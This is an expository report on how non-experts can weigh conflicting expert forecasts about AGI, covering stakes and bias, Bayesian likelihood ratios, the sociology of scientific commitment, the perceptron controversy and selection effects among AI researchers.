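# Expert Opinion on the Future of AGI: Personal Stakes, Public Statements and Track Records

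## Why experts on AGI are hard to judge

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans can. Company executives, academic researchers, forecasters and critics disagree about when it will arrive, and some doubt that present methods will lead to it at all. Governments, students choosing a degree and others whose plans depend on the answer usually cannot check the technical arguments, so they have to decide whom to believe.

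Leaders of the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), know what their unreleased systems can do, but they also raise money on the promise of what those systems will become. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says company leaders have the most visibility into the next generation of AI but also an incentive to hype it. In early 2025, these leaders were predicting AGI within two to five years. University researchers and professional forecasters mostly have less at stake, but they tend to see a system only once it is public, and the review also finds many problems with their forecasts.

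A person's timeline is their estimate of when AGI, or some stated milestone on the way to it, will arrive. A stake is anything they gain or lose if others believe a claim about AGI, or if the claim proves true. Shares are the obvious example, but a professor who has argued for twenty years that today's methods cannot produce general intelligence also has a stake, as does a campaigner whose cause looks more urgent if AGI is near.

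### What counts as AGI

Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in 1997, for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can do almost any kind of operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Legg and other Google DeepMind researchers recently tried to make the idea measurable. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) divides general intelligence into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes comparing an AI system on each one with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. It also calls for an independent third party to audit the tests and results, which is sensible because the researchers' employer builds AI systems.

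Other definitions use different standards. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5, which has since been superseded, a score of 57% on that scale. The forecasting site Metaculus uses four conditions, one of which involves robotics. 80,000 Hours points out that a system could meet all four and still be unable to do most remote office jobs.

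These differences can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain.

Two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they define the term differently. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several types of definition to test the claim that current systems already are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under a definition based on task performance but failed under definitions based on psychological testing, the efficiency of learning new skills, and graded levels of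 capability. It could not be judged under an economic definition without data on how much labour the systems replace. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so another assessor might score some of these differently.

People can choose a definition of AGI that serves their interests. Whoever sets the threshold decides when a company can announce that it has built AGI, and that announcement can move share prices and trigger regulation. Aguilera Briones argues that people who profit from a particular verdict are less independent when they define AGI, though not necessarily wrong, much like a firm that writes its own safety standard. A forecast of "AGI by 2030" therefore means little until the speaker says what would count as AGI.

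### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He defined this layperson, the "novice", as someone who either has no opinions in the field or does not trust them enough to use them. A novice can still consider five things: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree with each, how other experts rate the two (including their formal credentials), the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

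A novice can learn only a little about experts by assessing their arguments. Many of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice can't tell whether they are true. Even when the novice accepts the premises, it takes expertise to see how strongly they support the conclusion. But if one expert in a debate answers every piece of the opponent's evidence and the opponent never manages a reply, the novice has some reason to think the first expert knows more. Goldman is wary of going much further, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. The same caution applies to executives whose job includes explaining their companies.

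The weight of agreement among experts depends on how they came to agree. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand such followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own word. Ratings and credentials have a related weakness, because the people who award them generally give them to candidates who accept what the field already considers basic.

Goldman treats it as common sense that if two people give contradictory reports and only one has a reason to lie, that person loses credibility. An interest can also bias a sincere judgement. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the analyses with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those paid for by drug companies. This does not prove that money biased anyone's judgement, since companies may have paid mainly for analyses of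 their more promising drugs. Either way, a listener who hears only that a company-funded analysis was favourable should discount it.

Two complications in Goldman's account bear directly on AGI. First, both experts often have compromising interests, so comparing those interests does not favour either expert. Second, a whole field can share a bias, for instance when its members compete for funds by overstating their results to outsiders. A novice who compares members of such a field will find reassuring agreement despite the bias.

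Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of the five. A novice seems to need expertise to know whether an expert's past answers were right, but Goldman points out that some statements become checkable with time. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether an eclipse would darken Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. An expert who keeps getting such things right must know something. Nobody can build up a record of predicting AGI, because it is a single event. But forecasts of smaller steps in AI can be checked, and there are now enough of them to score.

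Some doubt that novices can judge experts well, or that experts deserve deference. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices, so an expert with nothing to gain may still be badly wrong. But the alternative is for laypeople to settle the technical question alone. Even *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later paper critical of Goldman's approach, calls that extremely unpromising, because experts' training gives them a large advantage.

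### What follows from a motive

If a speaker who predicts AGI soon owns many shares in an AI company, that does not show the prediction is false. Concluding that it does commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief true or false merely by where it came from.

Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains why it is harder to discredit a belief by its origin than to support one. Some ways of forming beliefs are reliable. For example, a person with good eyesight who looks at a cat a few feet away in daylight will almost always be right about where it is. Learning that a belief was formed in such a way is evidence for it. Wishful thinking is unreliable, but it does not systematically produce false beliefs. Klement compares it to a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random and is right about half the time. A process counts against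 a belief only if it is "anti-reliable", meaning that it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones, and such processes are rare. Learning that someone believes in AGI because they want to therefore removes a reason to agree with them, but does not give a reason to think the opposite.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) that a belief's history matters unless the independent evidence is very strong. Someone who once bet money that there is no largest prime number may badly want to believe it, but the bet is irrelevant because there is a proof. Without the proof, the bet would be a reason to doubt their word. Similarly, if a friend says the CIA is tapping their phone and then turns out to suffer from persecutory delusions, most people would take the report less seriously. They have lost a reason to believe it,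 even though the CIA might still be listening. A layperson listening to rival forecasts of AGI does not have such strong independent evidence.

Klement's and Boudry's papers have more in common than their titles suggest. Klement describes a common argument that a belief is probably true because the best explanation for people holding it is that they have noticed its truth. Much of the public's trust in AGI forecasts rests on this kind of argument. People assume that those building the systems expect AGI soon because they have seen evidence that it is coming. But a motive could also explain the prediction. If the speaker would probably have made it without such evidence, their prediction does little to show that they have seen any.

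### Putting a number on it

Probability theory turns "would have said it anyway" into a quantity. Let H be the claim that AGI will arrive within five years, and let S be the event that a certain speaker says so. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, states that

P(H given S) = P(S given H) × P(H) / P(S)

The same formula holds for not-H. Dividing the first version by the second cancels P(S) and leaves

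P(H given S) / P(not-H given S) = [P(S given H) / P(S given not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)]

The last bracket is the listener's odds that the statement is true before hearing it. The bracket before it is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the speaker is to make the statement if it is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the further the ratio is from 1, the more the listener should change them.

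A listener might start out believing there is a 30% chance that AGI will arrive within five years, meaning it arrives in time in thirty of a hundred equally likely futures. An executive might say "AGI within five years" with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.6 if it is false, while a neutral speaker would say it with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for any real speaker.

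| What the listener hears | Futures with AGI in five years (of 30) | Futures without it (of 70) | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The executive says it | 27 | 42 | 1.5 | about 39% |
| The neutral speaker says it | 24 | 14 | 4 | about 63% |
| The executive declines to say it | 3 | 28 | 0.25 | about 10% |

The executive announces AGI in 69 of the hundred futures, and the claim is true in 27 of those, which gives 39%. The executive is slightly more likely than the neutral speaker to announce AGI when it is coming, but the 0.6 chance of making the same announcement when it is not weakens the testimony. If that chance also rose to 0.9, the ratio would be 1 and the listener would stay at 30%. The listener would drop below 30% only if the executive were more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true, which is Klement's anti-reliable case.

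The last row may be the most useful. It shows that when an executive with every reason to predict AGI declines to do so, the refusal is informative. A neutral speaker's refusal would be equally strong evidence (0.2 against 0.8 is also a ratio of 0.25), so the executive's stake weakens only the evidence from a "yes". This assumes that the executive was free to speak, because commercial secrecy can produce the same silence whatever the truth is.

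A speaker with no stake must also know something to be informative. The neutral speaker in the table could not reach 0.8 and 0.2 without some knowledge. An honest outsider with no idea might predict AGI half the time in either kind of future, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1, the same as for a salesman who always says yes. The ratio reflects both access and motive, so a well-informed executive with a large stake can still be more informative than a disinterested guesser.

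Goldman uses the same ratio to show why agreement from the guru's followers adds no evidence. When a second expert agrees with the first, the listener should multiply by a further ratio. This is the probability that the second expert would agree if the claim is true, divided by the probability that they would agree if it is false, given in both cases what the first expert said. For a follower who always agrees with the first expert, the ratio is 1. It is also 1 for a follower who agrees only 40% of the time, if that rate is the same whether the claim is true or false.

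### The same questions for both sides

People tend to look for motives in those they already disagree with. C. S. Lewis called this "Bulverism", which means assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining why they believe it. An enthusiast can say that a sceptic is afraid of becoming obsolete as easily as a sceptic can say that an enthusiast is selling shares, but neither learns anything about AGI by doing so.

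Sociology of science has a rule against using politics, money and prejudice to explain only mistaken beliefs. David Bloor, at the University of Edinburgh, set it out in the 1970s as part of his Strong Programme for explaining scientific beliefs. He was objecting to historians and philosophers who explained mistakes this way but explained sound theories by the evidence for them. Kusch, in *Scientific Realism and Social Epistemology*, quotes the programme's four principles. Explanations should look for the causes of belief, including social causes, cover both true and false beliefs, be symmetrical ("The same types of cause would explain, say, true and false beliefs"), and apply to sociology itself. As Shahryari (2021) makes clear in *A Tension in the Strong Program*, the symmetry principle requires the same kinds of cause for true and false beliefs, but the particular causes may differ.

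Kusch's example is Steven Shapin's study of phrenology, the theory that the shape of the skull reveals a person's mental faculties. Phrenology appealed to Edinburgh's rising middle class in the early nineteenth century partly because it seemed to justify the new division of labour and their own advance. Its supporters also studied the brain closely, and were the first to recognise that grey and white matter have distinct functions. Their social interests help to explain why they held the whole theory, including the parts that were right. Anyone who had rejected all of it because of those interests would also have rejected the discovery about grey and white matter.

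In *Interview with David Bloor* (Briatte 2007), Bloor says that the symmetry principle requires "equal curiosity" about true and false beliefs. It presupposes that some beliefs are false, so it does not mean that all beliefs are equally good, as critics have often thought. Nick Tosh raises a more careful objection, which Kusch reports. He holds that a fact can help to explain why someone believes it, whereas a false belief has no such fact behind it, so the two kinds of explanation must differ somewhere. Tosh may be right about the history of physics, but his point matters little so far for forecasts of AGI, because nobody can tell which forecasts are true until their dates arrive.

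Tim Lewens offers a more useful objection here. Jim goes into a cave and sees Bigfoot while John sleeps outside. They then believe different things because of what each has encountered, and an account that mentioned only their interests would miss this. A lab employee who has worked with an unreleased model may be in Jim's position. So anyone asking why believers and sceptics hold their views has to consider what each person has seen as well as what each has to gain.

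The calculation also works the same way for both sides. Suppose a committed sceptic has the executive's figures, with a 0.9 chance of saying "no AGI within five years" if that is true and a 0.6 chance if it is false. A listener who began at 30% for AGI should drop only to about 22% after hearing the sceptic say it. If the sceptic instead publicly declines to rule AGI out, the listener should go up to about 63%, the same as after a positive forecast from the neutral speaker. Bloor's fourth principle extends the inquiry to the listener, who may also own shares or have a job that AGI would threaten.

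A listener does best to start with what a speaker has staked on an approach or a published position, because those stakes affect the chance that the speaker would say the same thing regardless. The next step is to compare experts with different employers and specialisms, to see whether their opinions vary with their interests, their knowledge or the way people enter each group. For the leaders of AI projects, the listener then has to separate private belief from public statement and work out how much a company's secrecy reveals. The speaker's past predictions, compared with the record of AI forecasters in general, come after these steps because they can correct the earlier guesses about motive. Combining several experts' views into one estimate is worthwhile only after all of this.

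## Identifying what a researcher has staked on an approach

Financial stakes are the easiest to find, because company filings list what executives own and academic journals ask authors to declare financial interests. Researchers don't have to declare that they have spent thirty years on one approach, even though their skills, students, grants and reputation would all lose value if it failed. In this report, "commitment" means a stake of this kind, a long personal investment in an approach or a published position.

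### Six kinds of stake

Each person in the table has at least one stake that anyone can check. Having one does not make them insincere or wrong.

| Stake | A believer in AGI soon | A sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, co-wrote the 2020 paper on how language models improve predictably with scale | Yann LeCun is building an alternative to large language models |
| Career | Daniel Kokotajlo runs an organisation that forecasts rapid AI progress | Emily Bender, a linguist, is best known for arguing that language models do not understand language |
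| Money | Leopold Aschenbrenner runs an investment fund built on his forecast that AGI is near | Michael Burry, an investor who calls the AI boom a bubble, disclosed bets against two AI companies in 2025 |
| Institution | Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, which he co-founded to build AGI | Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), on the limits of reasoning models, while Apple trailed its rivals in AI |
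| Moral mission | Eliezer Yudkowsky campaigns to stop AI that he expects would kill everyone | Timnit Gebru campaigns against present harms of AI, and argues that talk of AGI distracts from them |
| Past predictions | Ray Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029 since 1999 | Gary Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall |

Most of these people belong in several rows. LeCun, for example, also has a company, investors and many public statements to defend.

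It matters whether a person gains from being believed or from being right. A founder raising money gains as soon as investors believe the forecast. An investor who has quietly bought shares gains only if the forecast is roughly correct, or if other people come to believe it before the investor sells. The purchase is therefore some evidence of what the investor thinks, while a speech recommending the same shares a week later is much weaker evidence. Yudkowsky's campaign gains support if people believe him, but he says he will die if his forecast is correct.

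To find the less visible stakes, a listener can ask what the speaker would lose next year by publicly changing their mind. A tenured professor might face some embarrassment and lose a few invitations, while a campaigner might lose their colleagues and their sense of purpose, which could easily be worse than losing money.

### How scientists describe their own commitments

In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that he thought governed science. One of them, disinterestedness, requires scientists to put the advance of knowledge ahead of personal gain. Merton thought scientists followed this norm because they checked each other's results so closely that distorting results rarely benefited them, not because they were unusually selfless. This check is much weaker for AGI forecasts, because colleagues cannot test a forecast in the laboratory.

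Ian Mitroff, a researcher at the University of Pittsburgh's business school, studied how actual scientists compared with the ideal. *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research* describes his interviews with more than 40 scientists who worked on the Apollo missions. He interviewed each of them four times over three years, between Moon landings, to follow their opinions as new lunar samples came back. He also asked them which colleagues were most likely to hang on to their pet theories whatever the samples showed, and the same three names kept coming up.

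The scientists then rated these three, two other colleagues and themselves on ten scales, such as biased to impartial and creative to unimaginative. They rated the three as biased, aggressive and rather rigid, and also as the most creative people in the group. They rated the colleague they considered most typical of the programme as neither creative nor unimaginative. Over the three years, the scientists saw virtually no change in the three men's positions on theories long associated with them.

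Nearly everyone Mitroff interviewed laughed at the idea of the dispassionate scientist. Several said commitment was useful because without it nobody would struggle with the physical and bureaucratic obstacles to collecting lunar data. Some also admitted to exaggerating. One told him, "The statements you make in public are actually stronger than you believe in." Another said scientists had to overcommit themselves to get a hearing, though anyone who went too far would look like a crackpot. If AI researchers behave the same way, the public mostly hears from people who have learned to overstate their views, and sceptics are as likely to do this as believers.

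In *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974), Mitroff argued that science has a second set of norms that conflict with Merton's and reflect its personal character. That may be too generous, since Mitroff himself grants that many of the reasons the scientists gave for their commitment were rationalisations. He also singled out three scientists because people had already called them stubborn, and his evidence about them comes from rivals, some of whom plainly disliked them.

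The ratings do not measure whether the three were right. In the years after the interviews, planetary scientists came to favour a theory that was not seriously debated until the mid-1970s, that the Moon formed from the debris of a giant collision. The main theories that people defended during Apollo all lost support to it, so the passion behind them was a poor guide to the answer.

### Do old views die with their holders?

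The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. If he was right, committed experts almost never change their minds, and a listener should give less weight to the views of older ones.

David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested this claim in 1978 against the reception of Darwin's theory of evolution. Nintil's *Age and science*, a blog review of research on ageing scientists, gives their main figures. Ten years after Darwin published the theory, 50 of the 67 scientists in the sample had accepted it. The 50 had an average age of 39.6, compared with 48.1 for those who still rejected it. But age explained less than 10% of the variation in who accepted the theory, and the younger scientists who accepted it did so no sooner than the older ones.

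Other tests have given mixed results. The largest that Nintil describes covers 28 controversies and almost four thousand scientists. Those younger than average were 1.6 times more likely to support the new idea, but the effect varied a lot. It was strong for Freud's psychoanalysis and absent in a nineteenth-century dispute over spontaneous generation. Young scientists were also no more likely to believe in polywater, a form of water that turned out not to exist.

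In geology, the age effect was reversed for a time. The sociologist Peter Messeri followed 96 North American earth scientists through the 1960s, as the field came to accept that the continents move. Those who had adopted the idea by 1963, when most colleagues still rejected it, were on average nineteen years further into their careers than those who had not. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, a recent paper that reviews this evidence, suggests that older scientists could afford to be unorthodox because their jobs were more secure. If so, their willingness to accept the idea depended on how much they would lose by being wrong, which age indicates only roughly.

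Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, took Planck's remark more literally. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They compared the 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked with about 31,000 similar subfields whose eminent scientists had survived. After a scientist's death, the number of papers in the subfield by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ended up among the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%.

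Most of the extra papers came from outsiders who had done little or no work in the subfield before. Azoulay and colleagues think these outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. They found little sign that the stars had been keeping them out. Only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on a panel awarding government grants, and only three had edited a journal. The newcomers rarely overturned what the star had believed. They worked on the same central problems with more recent ideas from elsewhere.

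This is good evidence that a prominent scientist can affect what other people work on, but weak evidence about whether prominent scientists change their minds. For AGI, it matters mainly when counting how many experts hold a view. If few people in a field question its leading figure, the rest may be quiet because they expect to suffer for speaking up, so their silence adds little evidence beyond the leader's own opinion.

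A much larger study, of 12.5 million scholars by James Evans and colleagues, found that age has a gradual effect on what scientists read and produce. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) reports that the average age of the works a scientist cites rises by about a month with each year of their career. Older scientists are better at combining existing ideas in new ways, but produce less work that displaces old ideas. Evans attributes some of this to the audience, comparing well-known scholars to ageing musicians whose fans want the old hits. Well-known commentators on AI probably face the same pressure, since programmes invite them to repeat the view that made them famous.

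### The perceptron controversy

A famous case of commitment in AI is Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory who developed the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. A neural network is a system of simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strengths, or weights, of its connections. Rosenblatt's approach competed with symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Neural networks later became the basis of nearly all modern AI, including the language models that many people expect to lead to AGI.

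Both sides had a lot at stake. Rosenblatt had US Navy funding and had made bold public claims. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the Navy expected his machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert were leaders of symbolic AI at MIT, which competed with Rosenblatt's approach for researchers and government money. In *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the website The Daily Papert, Papert says he is not a neutral observer of the subject. He also acknowledged that some hostility lay behind his and Minsky's work on perceptrons, and that they had wanted to stop money and effort from being wasted.

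Their book *Perceptrons* (1969) proved that simple perceptrons cannot do certain things. The best-known example is "exclusive or", which means answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a unit adds up the weights of whichever inputs are on, and answers yes if the total is above a threshold t. Call the weights a and b. The unit has to meet four conditions:

- With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the answer must be no, so t is at least 0.
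- With only the first input on, the answer must be yes, so a is greater than t.
- With only the second input on, the answer must be yes, so b is greater than t.
- With both on, the answer must be no, so a + b is at most t.

If a and b are each greater than t, then a + b is greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so a + b is greater than t. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights will work. Minsky and Papert proved more general results. For instance, a perceptron cannot compute whether the number of dark points in an image is odd or even unless at least one of its units takes input from every point.

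Researchers at the time knew that an extra layer of units between input and output solves the problem with "exclusive or", but they had no good way to train that layer. Minsky and Papert's intuitive judgement was that extending perceptrons to more layers would be "sterile", though they had no proof that training the extra layer was impossible. Many people later remembered the theorems and the judgement as a single result.

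In what Olazaran (1996) calls the official history, in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Minsky and Papert showed that progress with neural networks was impossible and that researchers had to abandon the approach. Olazaran argues that this version took hold because symbolic AI was becoming an established field, with its own funding and authorities, and the story helped to justify its position. Specialists had considerable room to interpret Minsky and Papert's results differently. After neural network research revived in the late 1980s, people rewrote the official history.

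People also left for reasons other than the book. *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993) describes how the dispute ended for each of the three main groups. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had turned to signal processing, where its methods worked well. The group at the Stanford Research Institute had moved towards symbolic AI and robotics. Rosenblatt carried on with little money until he died in 1971. The first two groups had largely changed direction before the book appeared, which is hard to reconcile with the story that a single proof ended the research.

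A few researchers kept working on neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton began a doctorate on them in Edinburgh in 1972, though his supervisor kept urging him to switch to symbolic AI. In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method of training the layers between a network's input and output. It works backwards from the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to the network's error, then adjusts the weights accordingly. In 2012 a network that Hinton built with two students easily won a major image-recognition contest, and most of the field soon took up the approach.

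Minsky and Papert's judgement about extra layers was therefore badly wrong, though their theorems still hold. But the success of those who persisted with neural networks is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks. The networks that eventually worked needed far more data and computing power than anyone had in 1970, and Rosenblatt's early promises would have misled anyone who planned around them. People also mostly remember the researchers who persisted with the approach that won. Douglas Lenat was at least as persistent. In 1984 he began writing out common-sense knowledge by hand for his Cyc system, and he worked on it until he died in 2023, by which time neural networks had overtaken it.

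Suppose that in 1975 there were twenty unfashionable approaches to AI, each with a few devoted supporters, and that two would eventually succeed. If all the supporters were going to persist whatever happened, their persistence could not have helped anyone pick the two. An observer would have needed evidence that differed between the approaches, such as outsiders joining one after seeing its results.

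Hinton was right about neural networks when most of his colleagues were wrong, which makes his opinion of what the networks can learn more valuable. That record adds much less weight to his predictions about timing, and his best-known forecast about jobs, that AI would soon replace radiologists, was wrong.

### Does the stake or the belief come first?

Researchers who have staked their careers on an approach usually believe in it. The commitment may have led to the belief, because people who have invested heavily in something find reasons to think they chose well. They may instead have chosen the approach because they already thought it was promising. Or something else, such as training or temperament, may have led to both the belief and the commitment.

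If a researcher's commitment to an approach produced their belief in it, the belief is weak evidence. If the belief came first, the commitment shows that the belief is sincere, but it isn't further evidence that the belief is true, because the commitment follows from the belief. If shared training produced both, ten people from the same laboratory may provide little more evidence than one, much like the followers of Goldman's guru.

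Experiments can separate these possibilities because the experimenter decides who gets which stake. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) randomly assigned people to play the plaintiff or the defendant in a real injury case, gave both the same evidence, and asked them to predict what the judge had awarded. Plaintiffs predicted larger awards than defendants, although accurate predictions would have earned them more money. The gap was much larger among people who learned their role before reading the evidence than among those who learned it afterwards. In the first group, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% in the second.

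A stake can produce a belief, mostly by affecting how people take in the evidence. Nobody can assign AI researchers to approaches at random, but their careers often show whether the stake or the belief came first. Minsky wrote his doctoral thesis on neural networks in 1954, before he became their best-known critic. His early investment did not stop him from changing his mind, although his later investment in symbolic AI may have helped to harden his criticism.

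Hinton changed his mind more recently. He joined Google in 2013 and left in May 2023, at 75, saying that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how this affected the company. He told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. He soon gave a new estimate of 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. He said that seeing what recent language models could do had changed his mind, and he left his job only after that, which suggests that the belief led him to change his stake. But he was also near retirement, so he had less to lose by leaving than a younger colleague would have.

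Hinton's warnings go only partly against his life's work, though people often treat them as especially credible for that reason. He has said that part of him regrets the work, which cannot be easy to say, and his words are good evidence that he is sincerely worried. But he still believes his main idea, that neural networks can be truly intelligent. A warning that they may soon surpass humans fits that idea very well, so it is not an admission that his approach failed.

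In 2013 Yann LeCun joined Facebook, now Meta, and founded its AI research laboratory. His 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed building AI around a world model, a system that learns to predict how its surroundings will change and what its own actions will do. He argued that large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, would not reach human-level intelligence, and he kept saying so while Meta spent heavily on them. In November 2025, a few months after Meta reorganised its AI work under a new chief, he announced that he was leaving to found a company. That company, AMI Labs, works on world models and announced in March 2026 that it had raised about $1 billion.

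LeCun's scepticism about language models predates his financial interest in it, so that interest cannot have caused it. He also expressed it when his employer would probably have preferred him not to. His scepticism may come from an earlier commitment, because he had argued for something like world models for years before language models became famous. He does expect human-level AI to arrive, but by another route. Because his stake has grown, his criticism of language models today is weaker evidence than the same criticism was in 2022. If he now said they would succeed after all, that would be striking evidence.

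LeCun and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. All three had worked on neural networks when the field was out of fashion. In May 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. LeCun did not sign, and has called such fears exaggerated. Their shared career-long commitment to deep learning cannot explain this disagreement, so a listener could not have used it to predict which of them would be alarmed. LeCun was then the only one of the three at a large technology company, but he did not come round to the others' view after he left Meta. That weakens the case that employers explain the disagreement, though three people are too few to settle the matter.

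### Pursuing an idea and believing it

The Apollo scientists said that science needs committed people, and philosophers have since worked out when this is true. Philip Kitcher, in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), pointed out that what is best for a scientific community can differ from what looks best to each member. To illustrate, suppose ten scientists want to solve a problem and there are two approaches. If all ten work on the more promising approach, it has a 60% chance of success. If only eight do, its chance falls to 55%, and the remaining two scientists would have a 20% chance with the second approach.

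If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36. Splitting up therefore gives the community a 64% chance of an answer, compared with 60% if everyone takes the same approach. But if each scientist joined the approach most likely to work, nobody would try the other one.

Kitcher suggested that ambition can help. If all ten scientists work on the favourite and each is equally likely to make the breakthrough, each has a 6% chance of getting the credit. If two of them work on the less promising approach instead, those two have a 10% chance each. Scientists who want to be famous will therefore spread out, which benefits everyone else. Stubbornness can have the same effect, since some people will stay with an approach after most others have left.

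Kevin Zollman, in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), studied a similar problem with computer simulations. His simulated scientists choose between two methods, one of which is slightly better. Each tests whichever method currently looks better to them, sees the results of the colleagues they are in contact with, and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The better method may, by chance, produce poor results early on. If all the scientists see those results, they may all drop the method, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake.

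Zollman found that groups whose members shared results with fewer colleagues were slower to agree but more likely to end up with the better method. Groups whose members began with strong opinions also did well, because some of them kept testing the unpopular method for longer. But when members had strong opinions and also saw few of each other's results, they often failed to agree in any reasonable time, and the disagreement no longer helped.

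One of Zollman's examples is the cause of stomach ulcers. In 1954 a researcher examined stomach samples from more than a thousand patients and found no bacteria living there. Most scientists dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. They were right, and later won a Nobel Prize. Something similar happened with neural networks after 1969, when most researchers heard the same bad news and stopped collecting evidence.

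These models explain how researchers' commitment to an approach can be good for their field and still mislead anyone listening to them. In Kitcher's example, the two scientists on the less promising approach are doing what the community needs, even though their work will probably fail and they can know this. The philosopher Larry Laudan pointed out in the 1970s that the reasons for pursuing a theory are different from the reasons for accepting it. An idea can be worth ten years of work because it would matter enormously if true, or because nobody else is trying it.

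Researchers can think an approach is worth betting on without thinking it will probably work. Listeners often miss this because scientists who need to attract funding and students rarely say their approach has only a 20% chance of success. LeCun's company is good evidence that he thinks world models are worth a large bet. But we can't tell from it whether he gives them a 30% or a 90% chance of leading to human-level AI, and the investors could make money at either figure. Similarly, an engineer who joins a frontier lab to build AGI may think it will probably take decades.

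It therefore helps to ask researchers how likely their approach is to work, and by when, instead of inferring it from what they work on. It also helps to ask how they would divide the money if they had to fund the whole field. Someone who gives their own approach a 20% chance, and would put most of the money elsewhere, is distinguishing what they work on from what they expect to succeed. That answer deserves more trust than the usual advocacy because it doesn't help them get their next grant.

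## Comparing experts with different employers and specialisms

If stakes shape what people believe about AGI, groups with different stakes should give different forecasts. For example, staff at a frontier lab should expect AGI sooner than university economists, whose pay does not depend on it. Several teams have now asked people in both positions the same questions. On most questions, the groups differ from each other much less than individuals within each group do, though there is some evidence that lab staff see a clearer path ahead than academics. Even a large gap between groups would not prove that stakes caused it, because people choose which group to join.

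### Optimists choose to work on AI

A selection effect is a distortion caused by who enters a group or who gets asked, and it can arise even if everyone answers sincerely. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, argues in *Selection bias from optimistic experts* that this happens in AI. In its view, forecasts depend partly on what people know and partly on unrelated things such as general optimism. People who are optimistic about AI are more likely to go into AI research, and researchers who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to work on AGI. Experts will therefore tend to expect AGI sooner than randomly chosen people who had learned the same things.

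In a hypothetical group of 1,000 students, half expect AGI soon and half do not. If 10% of the optimists and 2% of the sceptics go into AI research, the field gains 50 optimists and 10 sceptics. About 83% of these new researchers expect AGI soon, although they formed that opinion before they learned anything about AI. Among the other students, 48% are optimists, so career choice skews opinion far more in the small group that people call experts than in everyone else.

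The effect also depends on whose forecasts reach the public. When AI Impacts made this argument, 80% of the surveys it had recorded were of AI or AGI researchers, so an average of them would mostly have reflected the views of optimists. Forecasts that follow an explicit method, which other people can check, leave less room for this bias than personal judgement does, but most AGI forecasts rely heavily on judgement.

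Sceptics also self-select. A department known for criticising AI hype will attract students who already dislike that hype, and each believer who moves from a university to a lab leaves the remaining academics slightly more sceptical on average.

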